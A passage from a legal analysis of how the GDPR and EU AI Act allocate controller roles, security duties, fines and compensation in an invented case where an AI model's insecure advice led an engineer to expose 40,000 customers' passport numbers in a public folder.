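A vendor clearly has its own purpose when it keeps prompts to train models. The AEPD accepts that a provider's additional uses of data, such as for retraining or security, may be lawful, but expects the controller to check for and assess them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has gone further on private messages. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, it says that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private message services. It told them this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

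If the vendor trains on the pasted passport page, it needs its own legal basis for the training and owes duties directly to the people on that page. They could have a claim over the training even if nobody had ever opened the folder, but the training would not make the vendor a controller of the folder.

### The employee

Under Article 29, people who act under the authority of a controller or processor and have access to personal data "shall not process those data except on instructions from the ...". The engineer is one of these people in all three set-ups, and is not normally a separate controller or processor. Following bad advice doesn't change that, and the company remains answerable under the GDPR for the engineer's mistake.

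The company does not need to approve every setting for the engineer to be acting under its authority, because choosing settings is part of the job of maintaining its reports. If company policy prohibited public folders, the engineer disobeyed an instruction. But the purpose was still the company's, so the disobedience alone did not make the engineer a controller.

#### An account the employer never approved

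The roles for the folder would stay the same if the engineer had asked the question through a private account with a different assistant, provided the question contained no customer data. The engineer was still doing the company's work and opened the folder using the company's permissions. In Deutsche Wohnen (2023), a case about fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management did not know.

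The vendor's role is less clear if the engineer pasted passport numbers into the private account. The vendor has no contract with the travel company and takes no instructions from it. Under consumer terms, the vendor often decides how long to keep conversations and whether to train on them, which would make it a controller of the pasted data. The missing contract makes it hard for the vendor to claim it was acting on the company's behalf, but doesn't prove that it is a controller, since roles depend on what the parties do.

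Sending the data to the vendor can also be a personal data breach, separate from the open folder. In 2024 the Dutch regulator warned that it had received several notifications of such breaches. In one, an employee of a doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules.

A company that had banned private accounts might argue that it was not the controller for the pasting. In the Covid-app case, the Court said that a body which had helped to plan an app could avoid being a controller if it had expressly objected before the app's release. A ban on private accounts is a kind of advance objection, although the Court was discussing an outside developer's app, not an employee's work. The argument would be weak if the company knew that staff ignored the ban, or gave them no approved assistant. At best, it would cover the data sent to the vendor but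 not the folder, because the ban did not concern the permissions that the engineer used to open it.

#### An employee who uses the data for personal ends

The engineer's role changes if the engineer takes the data for private purposes. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant how to export the passport records, follows the advice, and uses the records to start a rival travel business. The EDPB guidelines treat an employee who processes data for their own purposes, distinct from the employer's, as a controller with all the resulting liabilities. The engineer would then need a lawful basis for using the records, and one would be very hard to find. A regulator could also fine the engineer personally.

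In 2019 the data-protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer €1,400 for using official systems to find a driver's phone number for private reasons. The authority did not attribute the lookup to the police force. The GDPR's exemption for "purely personal or household" activity did not protect the officer.

The travel company would still be the controller of its own storage of the records and would have to show that it had limited who could export them. It would not be a joint controller of the rival business's use of the records, because it did not help decide on that use. The vendor would still have no role if it gave only general instructions for exporting files and received none of the records.

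Whether an employee is acting for the company depends on their purpose, so the conversation records are important evidence. An engineer who writes "the report has to run by Monday" is working for the company, even if the method breaks its rules, while one who asks how to copy the files without leaving a trace probably is not. Mixed motives are harder to judge. An engineer who opens the folder partly to repair the report and partly to work on it from a personal laptop at home is probably still acting for the company, because they want the data only for the company's work.

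### Guidance still to come

Regulators acknowledge that AI agents make these roles harder to determine. The ICO's *Tech futures* report lists allocating controller and processor responsibilities through the supply chain among the new risks. On 8 October 2026, the ICO asked companies for evidence on issues including who counts as a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). This call is not binding, but the answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account in enforcement.

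The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together. Around the middle of that year, *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

The AEPD already expects controllers to document where data go when they use an agent and to identify each outside party's role. If the travel company had done this when it bought the assistant, it would have known before the incident whether the vendor had any GDPR duties for the passport data.

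## Test whether the deployer broke its security duty and what fine can follow

Of the two companies, only the travel company owes the passport holders a duty of security under the GDPR. A regulator would therefore focus on that company's own precautions and treat the assistant's bad advice as part of the background. In the invented case, the company probably broke its duty. The law allows a fine of up to €20 million, but under the method that EU regulators share, the fine would probably be closer to €1 million.

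### The security duty

The duty is spread over four articles. Article 5(1)(f) sets the principle that a controller must process personal data with appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised access. Under Article 24, the controller must put suitable measures in place, update them where necessary and be able to show that it complies. Article 25 requires it to plan for data protection from the start, and to ensure that personal data are not open by default to "an indefinite number of natural persons". Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

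Together these articles require security measures appropriate to the risk. A company does not have to buy every safeguard on the market, but it will struggle to justify leaving out a cheap, standard one.

The company can answer a claim under Article 25, which seems to fit a public folder exactly, by pointing out that the folder was private by default and became public only because the engineer changed the setting. Article 32 is the better basis for examining whether one engineer should have been able to do that alone.

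### Why a breach does not prove the security inadequate

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems and that data on more than six million people had appeared online. Several hundred of those people sued, and a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether the breach was enough to show that the agency's security had been inadequate. The CJEU held that it was not in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), Case C-340/21. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of breaches rather than eliminate it, so a controller must have the chance to show that its measures were appropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), an academic case note, calls this the first judgment specifically about those requirements.

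When someone claims compensation, the controller has to prove that its security measures were adequate. The CJEU based this on the controller's general duty to demonstrate compliance, which it also owes to regulators. A company facing a fine could still argue that the presumption of innocence puts more of the burden on the authority, because a fine is a punishment. The CJEU's compensation ruling did not settle that argument.

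Under the judgment, a court first identifies the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity, and then asks whether the measures suited those risks. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look at how the controller applied the measures and what effect they had in practice. A written policy against public folders would count for little if any engineer could create such a folder in a minute. An expert's report can help, but courts need not always order one and cannot treat it as conclusive.

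The CJEU's answer covers access by a "third party", meaning someone outside the controller's staff and control. The person who downloaded the passport numbers fits that description, so the travel company can rely on the ruling. But the ruling will probably help the company less than it could help the tax agency, because the agency could say that criminals had defeated its defences, while the travel company's folder had no protection.

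### Which measures a regulator could expect

The first step is to identify the risk. Names and passport numbers can help a criminal impersonate someone, so the possible harm is serious. The likelihood of harm depends on how easily an engineer could open the wrong folder by mistake, and this company made that mistake very easy. The company had also bought its staff a type of assistant that often gives insecure answers in tests.

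The company's defence would be weak if it argued that mistakes by AI assistants were too new to anticipate, because the engineer could have got the same advice from a colleague or an internet forum. The company needed safeguards against an engineer making a folder public for any reason, and those safeguards existed before AI assistants.

| Measure | What it would have done | In the invented case |
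|---|---|---|
| General block on public folders | Rejected the engineer's change | Absent |
| Limits on who may change access | Made the engineer ask someone responsible for access | Absent |
| Second reviewer | Given another person a chance to spot the mistake | Absent |
| Automatic check for public folders | Raised an alarm soon after the change | Absent |
| Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere | Left the outsider with unreadable files | Absent |
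| Rules and training for using the assistant | Made the engineer more likely to question the advice | Absent |

Failing to use the general block is the hardest omission to defend. The block costs almost nothing and works even when people are tired or in a hurry. It is also standard. Amazon, the largest cloud company, has turned on such a block by default for new storage since April 2023, and a company using a service like that would have to explain why someone had turned it off.

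The lack of encryption is nearly as hard to excuse, because Article 32 names encryption as an example of a suitable measure. The reporting job could still have run on encrypted data with access to the key.

With a second reviewer, every change takes two people's time, so a regulator might accept that a small company reserves such reviews for folders containing sensitive records. If the request for approval includes the assistant's confident explanation, it may also convince the reviewer, as it did the engineer.

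Rules and training are probably the weakest protection on their own. In experiments, general cautions have done little to help people tell good advice from bad, although explicit security instructions have changed how some users work. A useful rule would be specific, such as one requiring approval for any advice that widens access to stored data. A company could satisfy the AI Act's provision on AI literacy and still fail to meet Article 32 of the GDPR.

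A good combination of two or three of the six measures could have been enough. For example, encryption and a general block would have made the lack of a second reviewer much less important. With none of the six in place, the company has very little evidence to meet its burden of proof.

The result could be different if the travel company had blocked public folders and allowed exceptions only with a security specialist's approval. If the specialist misread the engineer's request for an exception and approved it, and the passport numbers leaked, the company could then argue, citing C-340/21, that appropriate measures had failed on one occasion. The regulator would want to know whether the approvals were genuine, and records of refused requests would be good evidence that they were.

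### When a regulator may impose a fine

A controller with inadequate security can be fined only if it infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. The CJEU ruled on this requirement in two cases on 5 December 2023, as Pingen (2024) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*.

The German case was *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (C-807/21, 2023). According to SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*, the property company was contesting a fine of over €14 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The CJEU held that a controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. Management need not have taken part in the infringement or known about it. The authority also does not have to identify a guilty individual first, although German procedure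 had seemed to require this.

This makes the travel company's negligence fairly easy to establish. It knew, or should have known, that it kept unencrypted passport numbers in storage that a single engineer could open to the internet. The regulator does not have to find out which manager decided against encryption, or whether anyone considered it. The engineer's reliance on the assistant may have been understandable, but that does not excuse the earlier storage decisions.

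Under the same ruling, the engineer's carelessness can also count against the company. But an employee's mistake is punishable only if the company infringed the GDPR, and it may not have done so if its measures were appropriate.

In the other case, C-683/21, which arose from the Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The regulator cannot do so if the processor used the data for its own purposes, or departed so far from the controller's arrangements that the controller cannot reasonably be taken to have agreed to the processing.

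The rule has no effect in advice-only use, where the vendor is not a processor of the exposed data. It would matter if the assistant ran on the vendor's servers and opened the folder itself. The regulator could then fine the travel company for the vendor's processing, even though no employee had chosen the setting. It could also consider fining the vendor, because Article 32 applies to processors too.

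### The maximum fine

The GDPR sets two levels of maximum fine. Each is a fixed sum or, for a company, a percentage of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

| Articles infringed | Fixed sum | Share of €200 million turnover | Maximum for the travel company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 32, 33 or 34 (maximum set by Article 83(4)) | €10 million | 2%, or €4 million | €10 million |
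| 5(1)(f) (maximum set by Article 83(5)) | €20 million | 4%, or €8 million | €20 million |

The same weak security can infringe both Article 32 and Article 5(1)(f), so the regulator can double the maximum fine by relying on the general principle as well as the detailed rule. It can't add the two limits together to reach €30 million, because Article 83(3) caps the total fine for linked processing operations at the limit for the most serious infringement. Article 24 appears in neither list, so breaking it does not lead to a fine by itself.

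The percentages raise the limit only when turnover exceeds €500 million. The travel company could exceed that threshold if it belonged to a larger group, because the CJEU held in Deutsche Wohnen that the limit depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit. If the group had a turnover of €2 billion, the 4% limit would be €80 million.

### The likely fine

Article 83(2) lists the factors a regulator must consider, and the EDPB has turned them into a five-step method. The regulator identifies the conduct and the infringements, sets a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the legal maximum, and asks whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. JD Supra (2022), reporting on the draft, says all EU authorities must use the same starting points, though they then tailor the fine to the case.

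The EDPB suggests a starting amount of up to 10% of the legal maximum for infringements of low seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high. The regulator may then reduce this amount for smaller companies. The final guidelines changed how this reduction works, according to National Law Review. For a company with a turnover between €100 million and €250 million, the regulator may reduce the fine to 15–50% of the starting amount.

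| Seriousness | Starting amount, from a €20 million maximum | After the reduction for size |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to €2 million | Up to €1 million |
| Medium | €2 million to €4 million | €300,000 to €2 million |
| High | €4 million to €20 million | €600,000 to €10 million |

To judge seriousness, the regulator considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, the type of data, and whether the company acted intentionally. In the travel company's favour, it acted negligently rather than deliberately, and the folder was open for only nine days. But the breach affected 40,000 people, and someone took the data. Passport numbers are not a special category of data under the GDPR, as health data is, but the EDPB treats national identification numbers, which are similar, as data whose spread can cause immediate harm.

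Medium seems the most likely classification, though a regulator could defend high. The nine days cover only the exposure. If the company had stored the passport numbers unencrypted and without a block for years, the regulator could treat the infringement as having lasted that long.

The company's turnover of €200 million puts it in the upper part of its size band. If the regulator chose 40% from the permitted 15–50%, a medium infringement would give €800,000 to €1.6 million, or €20 to €40 per person affected. The 40% is only an illustration, and the EDPB's method allows regulators to depart from such figures.

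The remaining factors can raise or lower the fine. It would help the company to have closed the folder soon after discovering the breach, warned people promptly and cooperated with the regulator. An earlier infringement of a similar kind, or an ignored order from the regulator, would increase the fine. The regulator also considers how it learned of the breach, so a company that reports the breach itself is better placed than one exposed by a journalist.

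The assistant's advice is most relevant to two of the listed factors, the negligent character of the infringement and the company's degree of responsibility. The company can argue that its engineer consulted an approved tool in good faith and got a plausible answer. The regulator can reply that the company gave staff that tool without any check on the changes it recommended. On these facts the advice should reduce the fine slightly, if at all, because it explains the engineer's decision but not why there was no block or encryption. The advice would deserve more weight if the company had tested the assistant on access questions before buying it, or if the vendor had given false assurances about its security advice.

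Instead of a fine, the regulator can issue a reprimand or order the company to improve its security. It can also combine an order with a fine.

### Fines for similar mistakes

Regulators have fined organisations both for employees' errors and for leaving records exposed online. In October 2024 the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 after staff answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet whose hidden sheet listed all 9,483 officers and staff. The ICO said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. In 2023 Sweden's regulator fined the insurer Trygg-Hansa 35 million kronor, about €3 million, because anyone could read other customers' documents by changing part of a web address. The flaw had exposed data on about 650,000 people for more than two years.

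The engineer's mistake is closer to the police case, where an employee released the data without understanding what the file would reveal. Trygg-Hansa's exposure is more like the open folder, but it affected many more people and lasted far longer. These differences are consistent with a lower fine for the travel company, although two cases from different countries are not enough to establish a typical fine.

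Neither fine concerned AI advice. It is unclear whether any regulator has yet imposed one that did, and such a case might be hard to recognise because the infringement would be the missing security measure. The published decision could give the cause as human error without mentioning the assistant.

### Notifying the regulator and the people affected

Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay, unless encryption has made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it.

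The travel company must do both, because an outsider has its customers' names and passport numbers in readable form. If it is established in the EU, the GDPR protects the 10,000 Californians as well as the 30,000 people in Germany. If the company becomes aware of the breach at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the regulator. It can send an incomplete report and add details later.

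The time when the company became aware of the breach may be less clear. Under the EDPB's test, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If the engineer thought that "everyone" meant everyone in the company, the 72 hours probably began when someone discovered the public folder. If the engineer knew that the folder was open to the internet and contained passport numbers, a regulator could argue that the company had known since the first day. The company would reply that the engineer did not recognise the change as a security incident. Whether the notification was late could therefore depend on the engineer's early statement about what the advice meant.

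Late notification is a separate infringement, with a maximum fine of €10 million. Under German law, an authority may use the notification in fine proceedings against the company only with the company's consent. This limits the risk that a prompt report will supply the evidence for a fine, though the authority can still gather evidence in other ways.

#### Access by colleagues

If the engineer had opened the folder to all the travel company's staff but not to the internet, this could still have been a personal data breach, as the Irish regulator's decision on Meta's stored passwords suggests. Employees are authorised to see only the data they need for their work, and most of the staff would not need to see passport numbers.

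The duty to notify depends on the risk. If the access log showed that nobody had opened the files, the company could reasonably conclude that a risk was unlikely and record the breach only in its own register. If an employee had copied the passport numbers to a personal device, the company would have to notify the regulator and probably the customers. Without a log, the company would find it hard to justify not notifying anyone.

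C-340/21 is slightly less useful to the company in this situation, because the CJEU limited its answer to access by third parties. But the reasoning applies equally well to colleagues, since the GDPR can hardly require a company to prevent all unauthorised access by its own staff if it doesn't require the company to prevent every outside attack.

### The proposed reform

The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 would relax the duty to notify the regulator of a breach. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). They would report through a national entry point that also receives notifications under other EU laws.

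The European Commission's original proposal already included the 96-hour deadline, as the privacy-software company TrustArc explains, but the Council of the EU did not accept it at first. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records that the Council's earlier drafts kept 72 hours because the higher threshold would leave only the more serious breaches to report. The Council changed its text to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies" because first reports will still contain little detail.

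The higher threshold would matter more. The travel company would still have to report its breach, since stolen passport numbers are likely to create a high risk. An internal exposure of nearly two hours, like the one that followed the agent's advice at Meta in March 2026, might no longer reach the regulator. Regulators would learn less about incidents in which bad advice caused a breach but little harm, though these could reveal a fault in a widely used assistant. Companies would probably still have to record them, because the amendments to Article 33 in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, do not change the duty to keep an internal register.

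The June draft would also have the EDPB issue guidelines on appropriate security measures under Article 32 and propose a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to cause a high risk. Guidelines that mentioned public folders or AI assistants would make it much easier to predict what a regulator expects. The draft would extend Article 25 to processors, which would give new duties to a vendor whose assistant reads or changes the deployer's data, but not to one whose assistant only gives advice.

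None of this is law yet. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) reports that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament, which must adopt its own position before negotiations can begin. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February 2027 and notes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

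## Work out who owes compensation under the GDPR

The people whose passport numbers leaked can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, whether or not the regulator imposes a fine. In the invented case, they can claim from the travel company but not from the vendor. The total depends more on how many people claim than on how much each person receives.

### What a claimant must prove

Under Article 82(1), anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or processor. Material damage is financial loss, such as the fee for replacing a passport, and non-material damage includes distress. A claimant needs an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them.

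Liability is fault-based, but the law presumes that the controller is at fault. The claimant must prove the damage and its causal link to the infringement. Under Article 82(3), the controller escapes liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage.

The travel company's infringement is its inadequate security, and under C-340/21 the company would have to prove that its security was adequate. The causal link is also clear, because either a general block or encryption would have kept the passport numbers from the outsider.

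An infringement can lead to compensation even if it does not involve processing data. The CJEU held this in March 2026 in Brillen Rottler (C-526/24), a dispute about a refused request for access to personal data. By the same reasoning, a customer defrauded because the company warned people too late could have a separate claim for the delay.

### GP v juris: blaming an employee

The CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), Case C-741/21, largely rules out the company's most obvious defence, that its engineer made the mistake.

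The claimant was a self-employed lawyer and a customer of juris, a German company that runs a legal database. In November 2018 he objected to any use of his data except to send newsletters he still wanted. He still received two advertising leaflets addressed to him in January 2019. He complained in April and asked for compensation, then received another leaflet in May and sent a bailiff to deliver his objection. Each leaflet contained a personal code that opened an order form on juris's website with information about him. A notary confirmed this in June.

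The lawyer sued for the bailiff's and notary's costs, and for non-material damage from losing control of his data. Juris replied that it had a system for handling objections. It blamed the delay either on an employee who had not followed instructions or on the excessive cost of acting on the objections. The regional court in Saarbrücken asked the CJEU whether an employee's error could excuse the company.

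The CJEU held in paragraphs 46 to 54 that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to its employees' negligence. It relied on the presumption of fault and on the rules governing employees. Article 29 allows employees to process data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 32(4) requires the controller to take steps to ensure this. The controller must therefore make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly.

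Juris also argued more narrowly that a controller should be exempt if it had met its own duties and an employee disobeyed it. The CJEU replied that the exemption is strictly limited. If someone under the controller's authority causes a personal data breach, the controller must prove that no breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage. It is not enough to show that an employee ignored an instruction, because the right to compensation would then lose much of its effect.

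Part of juris's narrower argument could still hold, since a controller that has met all its duties has no breach of its own that could have caused the damage. But the law firm Heuking notes in *Data protection breach* (2024) that the CJEU did not explain what a controller must do to ensure that employees follow instructions. Heuking expects successful exemptions to remain very rare.

The travel company would fail this test even if it had banned public folders and the engineer had ignored the ban, because it would still have to explain why its systems allowed the change.

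### Blaming the assistant

The juris ruling concerned a human error, so we can only infer whether blaming the assistant is a better defence than blaming an employee.

The company could argue that Articles 29 and 32(4) apply only to people under its authority. An assistant is not a person, and its vendor is an independent business whose product the company cannot fully inspect. On this view, bad advice is an outside event, like the attack on the Bulgarian tax agency.

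That comparison does not make the test any easier to meet. In juris, the CJEU took the causation test from C-340/21, where outsiders had caused the breach, so the company must prove the same thing whoever made the mistake. The advice also had no effect on the folder until the engineer followed it, so the company is again blaming an employee.

Blaming the assistant may even be a weaker defence than blaming a disobedient employee, because the engineer used a tool the company had chosen and paid for, while a disobedient employee has at least acted against the company's wishes.

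A November 2025 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) also suggests that a company cannot simply trust an outside supplier. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) describes the case. The day before its contract with a music-streaming service ended, a processor emailed the service to say that it would delete the users' data. It instead moved the data to a test system, and the data later appeared for sale on the darknet. The BGH found the service at least slightly negligent because it had relied on the email without getting confirmation of the deletion. The comparison with an assistant's advice is loose, because the supplier was a processor and its statement was a promise. But the travel company made a similar mistake when it let an outside product's answer take effect without checking it.

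### A deployer with sound safeguards

A careful company can sometimes avoid liability. On 2 March 2026 the higher regional court in Brandenburg applied the Article 82(3) exemption to a provider of cryptocurrency wallets, in a judgment quoted in *OLG Brandenburg* (Albrecht, 2026). In one of the two incidents in the case, an employee of the platform that ran the provider's online shop stole customer data.

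The court found that the provider had chosen its supplier carefully, because the platform was the market leader and had agreed by contract to comply with the GDPR. The platform had checked its support staff's qualifications, previous jobs and criminal records. The claimant argued that a second person should have approved access to the data, but the court considered this disproportionate for staff who need customer data all day. It added that no employer can completely prevent crime by its employees.

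As the deployer, the travel company would have its strongest case if it had blocked public folders and a security specialist had mistakenly approved an exception to the block after a genuine review. Having tested the assistant on access questions before buying it would also help. The exemption could well succeed on those facts.

The Brandenburg ruling would only partly help even this company. The thief in that case acted for personal ends, and BRANDI's law-firm article *Der Mitarbeiterexzess* explains that a company remains liable when an employee's act relates to their work, as the engineer's did. The court's view on second reviewers also concerned routine access to data it did not consider particularly sensitive. Making a folder of passport numbers public should be rare, so requiring approval would add little work. Choosing a market-leading assistant is also weaker evidence of care, since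 leading models often give insecure answers in tests.

### Damage without financial loss

Most of the people affected will not have lost money, so their claims depend on non-material damage. The CJEU sets no minimum level of seriousness for this damage, but claimants must prove that they suffered some damage beyond the infringement itself.

The CJEU's judgment in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (C-687/21, January 2024) shows the limits on compensation most clearly. Staff at a German electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's purchase and credit documents to someone else, and got them back within about half an hour. The CJEU held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be non-material damage, but that a claimant who only fears misuse has no claim if it is clear that the other person never learned what the documents contained.

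German courts then had to decide whether loss of control is damage in itself or only a possible cause of damage. In the leading case, unknown people had used Facebook's search function to match phone numbers with profiles, and data on more than 500 million users appeared online in April 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper. One user demanded €1,000. The regional court in Bonn awarded €250, and the appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing (2B Advice, *Facebook scraping*, 2024). On 18 November 2024 the BGH held that loss of control counts as damage in itself, even without misuse or any other noticeable consequence. It suggested about €100 in compensation and sent the case back to Cologne.

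Later rulings have filled in some details:

- In May 2025 the BGH's *Urteil VI ZR 186/22* (2025) confirmed that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation.
- In September 2025 the CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) dealt with a bank employee who had sent a job applicant's details to an outsider. Worry or annoyance can count as damage, but the applicant must prove having felt it.
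- In the music-streaming case of November 2025, the BGH held that earlier leaks of the same data may reduce the amount but do not defeat the claim.
- In Brillen Rottler, the CJEU held that non-material damage includes loss of control if the claimant actually suffered it. A court must also check that any fear of misuse is well founded.

The BGH's approach remains controversial. Clyde & Co argues that the CJEU treats loss of control only as a possible cause of damage, and that nobody can lose control of the same data twice. It also points out that lower courts need not follow the BGH, and that a court in Bremen has declined to. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) interprets Brillen Rottler as supporting the BGH. This interpretation fits the wording better, although critics can point to the requirement to have "actually suffered" the loss. A court in Erfurt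 had asked the CJEU about the point directly, but the question was withdrawn before the CJEU answered.

The travel company's customers have a fairly strong case under either view, because an outsider has their names and passport numbers and their fear of identity fraud is reasonable. Their case would be much weaker if the folder had been open for nine days but nobody had downloaded anything. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) makes this point about data on unsecured servers, because exposure does not prove that anyone copied the data.

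The access log is therefore crucial evidence for claimants as well as the regulator. Without it, claimants might struggle to prove that anyone had seen their data. A court could then require the company to explain what its systems recorded, since claimants cannot find this out themselves.

### What each person could receive

The GDPR contains no scale for compensation, so national courts apply their own rules. Under Juris and Quirin Privatbank, the payment must cover the damage and nothing more, so courts cannot adjust it for the seriousness of the infringement or the degree of fault. Several infringements affecting the same person do not automatically increase it. The assistant's bad advice cannot reduce the compensation, although it might slightly reduce the company's fine.

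German awards vary widely, even for similar infringements. Most of the recent awards below concern Meta's or other companies' tracking tools, which collect data about people's activity on other websites and apps.

| Court and date | Infringement | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| BGH, November 2024 | Scraped Facebook data | About €100, suggested |
| BGH, January 2025 | Entry that allegedly led to a refusal of credit | €500 |
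| Munich, December 2025 | Tracking tools | €250, €500 and €750 in three cases |
| Brandenburg, August 2026 | Meta's tracking tools | €2,000 |
| Hamm, September 2026 | Meta's tracking tools | €750 |

The claimant in the credit case had asked for €6,000, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz Ticker Februar 2025* (2025). The BGH upheld the lower sum because she had not shown any specific financial loss.

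The scraping case is the closest to the open folder, because both involve outsiders copying data that a company failed to protect. Passport numbers are more useful to a fraudster than phone numbers, however, which could justify more than €100. Awards for tracking are a less useful guide, because tracking can continue for years and reveal much more about a person's habits. Someone who proves serious consequences could receive far more. The EU's General Court awarded €50,000 to a person whose career and health had suffered from a disclosure by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* explains that the case fell under separate rules for EU institutions.

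### The total, and what collective actions change

At €100 each, the 30,000 people in Germany would receive €3 million. If only 5% of them claimed successfully, 1,500 people would receive €150,000 in total.

| Award per person | All 30,000 succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | €3 million | €150,000 |
| €500 | €15 million | €750,000 |

The 5% is an assumption, but few people are likely to claim when they sue individually, because court and lawyers' fees can exceed €100 and claimants risk paying them if they lose. With awards of €100, compensation would exceed the low end of the likely fine, €800,000, only if more than 8,000 people won. If the GDPR also covers the 10,000 Californians, the maximum at €100 each rises to €4 million.

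Collective actions can raise participation. The EU's 2020 Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations seek compensation for many consumers at once, including for GDPR infringements. Each member state decides whether people must join the action or are included unless they opt out. Germany requires people to register, so a German action would make claiming cheaper and easier but would not automatically include all 30,000. In a country with an opt-out rule, such as the Netherlands, a successful action could bring the total much closer to the full €3 million.

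German law also requires the claims in a collective action to be similar. Taylor Wessing's commentary on juris suggests that GDPR claims may fail this requirement because a court must assess each person's damage individually. The BGH's approach weakens that objection. All 30,000 people lost control of the same kinds of data in the same download, so a court could award a standard sum for that loss. Claims for anxiety or actual fraud would still need individual evidence.

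Public bodies and big platforms could owe much more. In August 2026 the CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele said on Latvian television that all 1.2 million victims of a cyberattack on the country's road-traffic authority could claim for moral harm, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). At €100 each, compensation would total €120 million. Her remark was not a ruling, and under the CJEU's case law each person would still have to prove damage.

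The commentary *Kontrollverlust über Facebook-Daten* (2025) warns that mass claims could threaten a company's existence even if individual awards are moderate. The travel company could probably survive a €3 million bill, which is 1.5% of its turnover. A bill of €15 million would be 7.5% of turnover and might exceed its annual profit.

### When the vendor has to pay

A processor's liability is narrower than a controller's. Under Article 82(2), a processor owes compensation only if it broke a GDPR duty aimed specifically at processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor could meet this condition if its assistant ran on the vendor's servers and had access to the folder. For example, the company might have told the vendor that the assistant must never change access settings, and the assistant might have changed the folder's settings anyway.

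If both companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82(4) makes them jointly and severally liable. A customer with a €100 claim can then collect the whole sum from either company, though not from both. This matters most if one company is insolvent.

Suppose the travel company pays €150,000 in compensation and a court finds the vendor 30% responsible. Under Article 82(5), the travel company could claim back €45,000 from the vendor. The GDPR ties each share to responsibility for the damage but gives no formula, so a court would probably set the percentage based on records of what the assistant did and what the company permitted.

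None of these rules applies to the vendor when its assistant only gives advice, because the vendor is neither a controller nor a processor of the exposed data. Customers cannot claim from the vendor under Article 82(1) or (2), and it cannot be jointly liable under Article 82(4). The travel company cannot recover compensation from the vendor under Article 82(5) either, even if a court accepts that the advice was the main reason the engineer opened the folder. If the travel company became insolvent, its customers would have no other company to claim from under the GDPR.

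Recital 146 leaves open claims under other EU or national laws. The vendor's exposure therefore depends on whether one of those laws makes it liable for giving bad advice or for selling a product that gives it.

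## Check what the EU AI Act required of the vendor and the deployer

The AI Act regulates vendors directly, but it provides little basis for finding that the travel company's vendor broke a rule. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which usually do not include an assistant that answers an engineer's question about storage. Even for high-risk systems, most of the relevant duties start only on 2 December 2027. The main duty in force that is relevant to the incident concerns staff knowledge of AI, and legislators weakened it in July 2026.

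### Whether the assistant is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples.

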